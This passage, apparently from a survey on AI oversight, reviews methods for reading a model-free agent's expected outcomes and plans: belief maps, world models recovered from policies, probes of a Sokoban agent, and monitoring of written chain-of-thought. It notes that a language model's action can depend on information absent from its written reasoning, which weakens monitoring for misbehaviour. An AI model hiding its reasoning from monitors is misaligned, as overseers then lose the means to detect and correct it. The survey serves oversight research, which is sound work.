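The survey found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the selected plans. None of the evaluation resources it examined measured the accuracy of the model's internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm and timely intervention all in the same system. The survey therefore can't estimate how often a physical robot would act on an adversarial plan, or how often an overseer would notice in time to stop it.

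## How much can be read from an agent without a world model

An overseer can learn more from a planner's predictions than from a model-free agent, even when the predictions are hard to read or wrong, but this depends on how much people can extract from the model-free agent. Two theorems seem to conflict on this. According to one, people can't use an agent's learned values to recover the future it expects, but according to the other, they can recover an entire world model from its choices.

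### One value, two expected futures

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to explain a model-free agent's actions by what the agent expected them to achieve. They first asked whether the Q-values of a fully trained agent already contain that information, and used a decision process with two steps to answer the question.

The agent starts in state s₀. Action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, and neither move earns a reward. The agent then chooses once more, and the episode ends with one of these rewards:

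| State | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

An agent that has learned the task can get 2 by either route, so Q(s₀, a₀) and Q(s₀, a₁) are both 2. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through s₁ or s₂. More generally, the theorem shows that whenever an environment has more than one optimal policy, no method can guarantee to recover the expected future from a trained agent's values. Yau and colleagues conclude that engineers have to collect this information while the agent is learning.

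The robot's Q-value of −11 for the short route is ambiguous in the same way. But the theorem is narrower than the conclusion suggests, because a reader who also knew where each action led could see that a₀ leads to s₁ and then follow the agent's highest-valued action from there. Someone with a simulator could run the agent and watch what it does.

Yau and colleagues point out that a simulation shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Suppose the robot trained in a room where the vase was glued to its stand. A simulation of the real room would show the vase breaking, although nothing in the robot's training had led it to expect that.

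The proof is also limited to the numbers that a value function outputs. Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand the computations that produce those numbers. A network that outputs 2 might still represent s₁ in the activations of a hidden layer, where a probe could find it.

### Recording what the agent expects

Their remedy is a belief map, written H(s, a). It records how often the agent expects to visit each state, and which actions it expects to take there, after taking action a in state s. The agent learns the map alongside its Q-values, using a matching rule:

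Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a\* is the action with the highest value there. The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and γ discounts future rewards and visits. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second rule therefore counts visits the same way the first adds up rewards. If both tables start at zero, multiplying every expected visit by its reward and adding the results always gives the Q-value.

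The map for the robot's short route would contain five ordinary steps with a penalty of 1 each and one step onto the vase's square with a penalty of 6, for a total of 11. The map for a longer route with no vase would contain eleven ordinary steps, also for a total of 11. The Q-values are the same, but anyone who compared the maps would see which route included the vase.

Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a simulated taxi. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games stopped drawing cards too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated its chance of going bust. In the taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that the agent valued equally, which is the situation the theorem describes.

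A model-free agent can therefore have a readable record of the outcomes it expects, but the record has limits. Yau and colleagues call everything in it an "intended outcome", so the label would cover side effects such as waking the dog if the state recorded whether the dog was asleep. An overseer could set the vase penalty to zero and recalculate the short route's cost as 6, but the record would still be based on the later actions the robot had learned under the old penalty. The robot would have to retrain to adapt to the change, whereas a planner could search again with the new penalty.

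The exact match between maps and values also holds only for tables. Neural networks start from random weights, so a map learned by a network can misrepresent what the agent expects. The method works best on small problems whose states are easy to display. Yau and colleagues suggest that a map for a harder problem could count human concepts, such as "a pinned knight" in chess, instead of raw states.

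### A world model recovered from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a different kind of agent, a goal-conditioned policy that can handle many goals. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its depth is the number of subgoals. The policy counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal with at most n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

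The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent must be able to see the whole state and reach any state from any other. A vase that stays broken would violate the last condition, so suppose someone replaces it after each breakage, and the robot breaks it 30% of the times it passes.

An overseer can recover that 30% by giving the robot a series of either-or goals. The robot can meet each goal either by turning left first and then breaking the vase at most r times in ten passes, or by turning right first and then breaking it more than r times. The overseer only needs to see the first turn, so the robot never has to make the ten passes.

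| r | Chance of at most r breakages | Chance of more than r | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The robot switches from right to left when r reaches 3, which is the median number of breakages in ten passes. The overseer can therefore estimate the probability as about 0.3, or more precisely by asking about more passes. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

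An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the theorem limits the error to

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability P is 0.3, the agent's failure rate is 10% and its maximum goal depth is 101, the error in the estimate is at most 0.07. This limit shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle deeper goals, but it is much less useful for rare events. If P were 0.001, the same agent's estimate could be wrong by nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at ordinary goals without an accurate model of rare accidents, which may be what an overseer worries about most.

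A second theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve on the next step. Even an optimal policy of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models' average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The procedure doesn't need access to a network's activations, so an outsider could use it on a system whose developer keeps the weights private, as long as the system accepts these unusual goals and tries to achieve them.

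### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of the agent's aims

The two theorems are compatible because they assume access to different information. Yau and colleagues ask what someone can infer from an agent's values for one task, while Richens and colleagues query a policy on many goals and combine the results.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show what lies between these cases. They rely on the fact that the value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to:

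Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′) + γV(s′) ]

Q-learning finds the values that fit a given world. P-learning takes the values, policy and rewards as given and finds the world model that fits them.

In a finite world where an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, the Q-values for one goal are enough to work out where each action leads, for almost every reward function. The reader calculates what each state is worth (the term in square brackets) and matches each action to the state whose worth fits the action's Q-value. This fails only if two states are worth the same. Yau and colleagues' example is such a case, because s₁ and s₂ are both worth 2. If the best reward after s₁ were 2.1, a reader could tell that a₀ led there. Engineers could avoid such ties by adding a little random noise to the rewards before training.

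Chance makes the problem harder because an action with a value of 1 might lead for certain to a state worth 1, or with equal probability to states worth 0 and 2. A second goal gives the same states different values, which rules out some of the possibilities. In general, someone reading the agent needs at least as many goals as there are states.

Fewer goals were enough in some experiments. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The models they extracted from these agents accurately predicted even how fast the joints would turn, although the rewards did not depend on joint speed. New policies trained entirely inside those models were almost optimal at reaching target speeds. Larger networks performed better at the original task and produced more accurate models. A capable model-free agent may therefore have learned much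 more about its environment than its ordinary behaviour shows.

None of this reveals the agent's goal. In another experiment, the researchers trained two agents to drive a car in a valley, one to reach four positions and the other to reach four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. An overseer who saw only the models would have little chance of telling which agent was trained to reach the speeds.

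Both methods require people to supply the agent's aim. P-learning needs the rewards, and Richens and colleagues' procedure needs an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given. They present their procedure, which derives a world model from a policy and a goal, as the complement of planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. An overseer who wants to discover an unknown aim needs inverse reinforcement learning, which can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several different environments.

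The recovered model may also differ from the agent's beliefs. The theorem is about the true dynamics, but an intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, depends on what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model. An overseer would then have to assume that the agent's behaviour was consistent with a single set of beliefs.

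Even if the recovered model is correct, the theorem proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An overseer could run the policy inside the recovered model and forecast that the vase would survive, but that prediction might not have affected the agent's choice. The same is true of forecasts printed alongside an imagination-trained policy.

### Limited senses and single rewards

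Real agents rarely see everything around them, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that fails half the time could be answering every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences of subgoals.

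The extension to agents with limited senses is weaker than it sounds, because its goals refer to the true state of the world even if the agent can't observe that state. A robot without a camera could be told to break the vase more than three times in ten passes, wander at random, and succeed without noticing. Only its first move would have to reflect the probabilities. If the goals referred to what the robot could observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

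Many model-free agents train on a single reward, so they can't be tested on other goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. In a world with n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is the best policy in an equal share of all possible worlds. Learning which one is best therefore narrows the possible worlds by a factor of mⁿ, or n log₂ m bits.

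In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, an agent's policy provides about 46 bits of information about that world. A full description of the world requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy describes only a small part of it. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. It assumes that the policy is optimal, has no memory and never randomises, and that the reader initially considers all worlds equally likely. It also counts only the information in the agent's actions, and a network's activations may contain far more.

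### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence about activations comes from the model-free Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. Before each move, the network updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks.

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts for each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled each square by what the agent went on to do, and trained linear probes to predict the labels.

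Even probes given only the 32 numbers for a single square did far better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares together as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, although some plans were missing an arrow.

The routes also changed from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some examples, the network first represented a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. To test whether extra computation improved the plans, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks.

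To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues tried to change them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random directions of similar size.

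| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely between sets of directions, but the overall difference is large, which is strong evidence that the plans the probes find help cause the agent's actions. The probes' readings therefore meet a condition that some plan records do not, such as those of planners whose critic or policy outweighs the predicted outcomes.

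However, the method needed a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers had to guess the right concepts, and Sokoban's simple rules made good guesses possible. The network's layout matched the board, so they knew where to look for each square. They could label the training data by watching what the agent did next, and they designed the test levels by hand. Researchers studying a household robot would have few of these advantages. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether model-free agents learn to plan in general.

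The probes also reveal less than a good plan record would. They show the route the agent is going to take, but not a score for each alternative. Similar probes on the robot might show that it was about to go left. They wouldn't show that the vase was the reason, or that the robot would break the vase to save six steps. An overseer would have to learn those things by changing the room, or by finding and altering the robot's representation of the vase.

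In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) got closer to an agent's reasons by editing the states that its value function evaluates. Their model-free agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the value function rated a state with both a diamond and the pickaxe above versions that lacked one or both, so it had learned to value more than the diamond alone.

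The values also helped to explain why 69% of the agent's episodes ended in lava. The agent was penalized for losing health but not for dying in lava, and its predicted future reward was usually negative just before it entered the lava. When the researchers trained an agent with a penalty for death, it no longer behaved this way. The values are useful evidence about an unintended aim, but they are indirect evidence because in this type of agent the value function guides training and a separate policy chooses the actions. The researchers also had to know the game well enough to decide which states to compare.

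### Agents that reason in words

The most capable agents now in use run on language models, and many write out their reasoning before they act. A language model controlling the robot might write that it will go left because the short route would break the vase. An overseer could read the predicted outcome, the rejected alternative and the reason for the choice without a decoder or a probe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can monitor the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

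Written reasoning is much easier to read than the vectors and distances in LeWorldModel's plans, but a language model's design does not guarantee that the text determines the action. If a planner chooses by search alone, its predictions determine which plan ranks first. A language model uses the same network to produce both the reasoning and the action, so information can influence the action without appearing in the text. An overseer could check for this by changing the written sentence to say that the short route would miss the vase, then letting the model continue. If the robot still went left, the sentence could not have been its only reason.

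In July 2026, Anthropic published direct evidence that its model Claude represents concepts it doesn't write down. The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find patterns in Claude's activations that each correspond to a particular word. A pattern can be active while Claude is writing about something else. These patterns are separate from Claude's written reasoning, and they emerged during training without anyone designing them. Claude can also report which concepts are active when asked.

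This work shows that written reasoning can be incomplete and gives overseers a way to look for what is missing. But a set of active words doesn't specify a plan. If "vase" and "break" were both active while the model was choosing a route, an overseer couldn't tell from those words whether the model was trying to break the vase or protect it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations into ordinary text, which could express such differences. Li and colleagues' warning about complicated probes applies here too, because a powerful translator might add details that the activations don't contain.

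Overseers may need these methods more as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) uses 25 expert interviews to examine how well current oversight would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken it.
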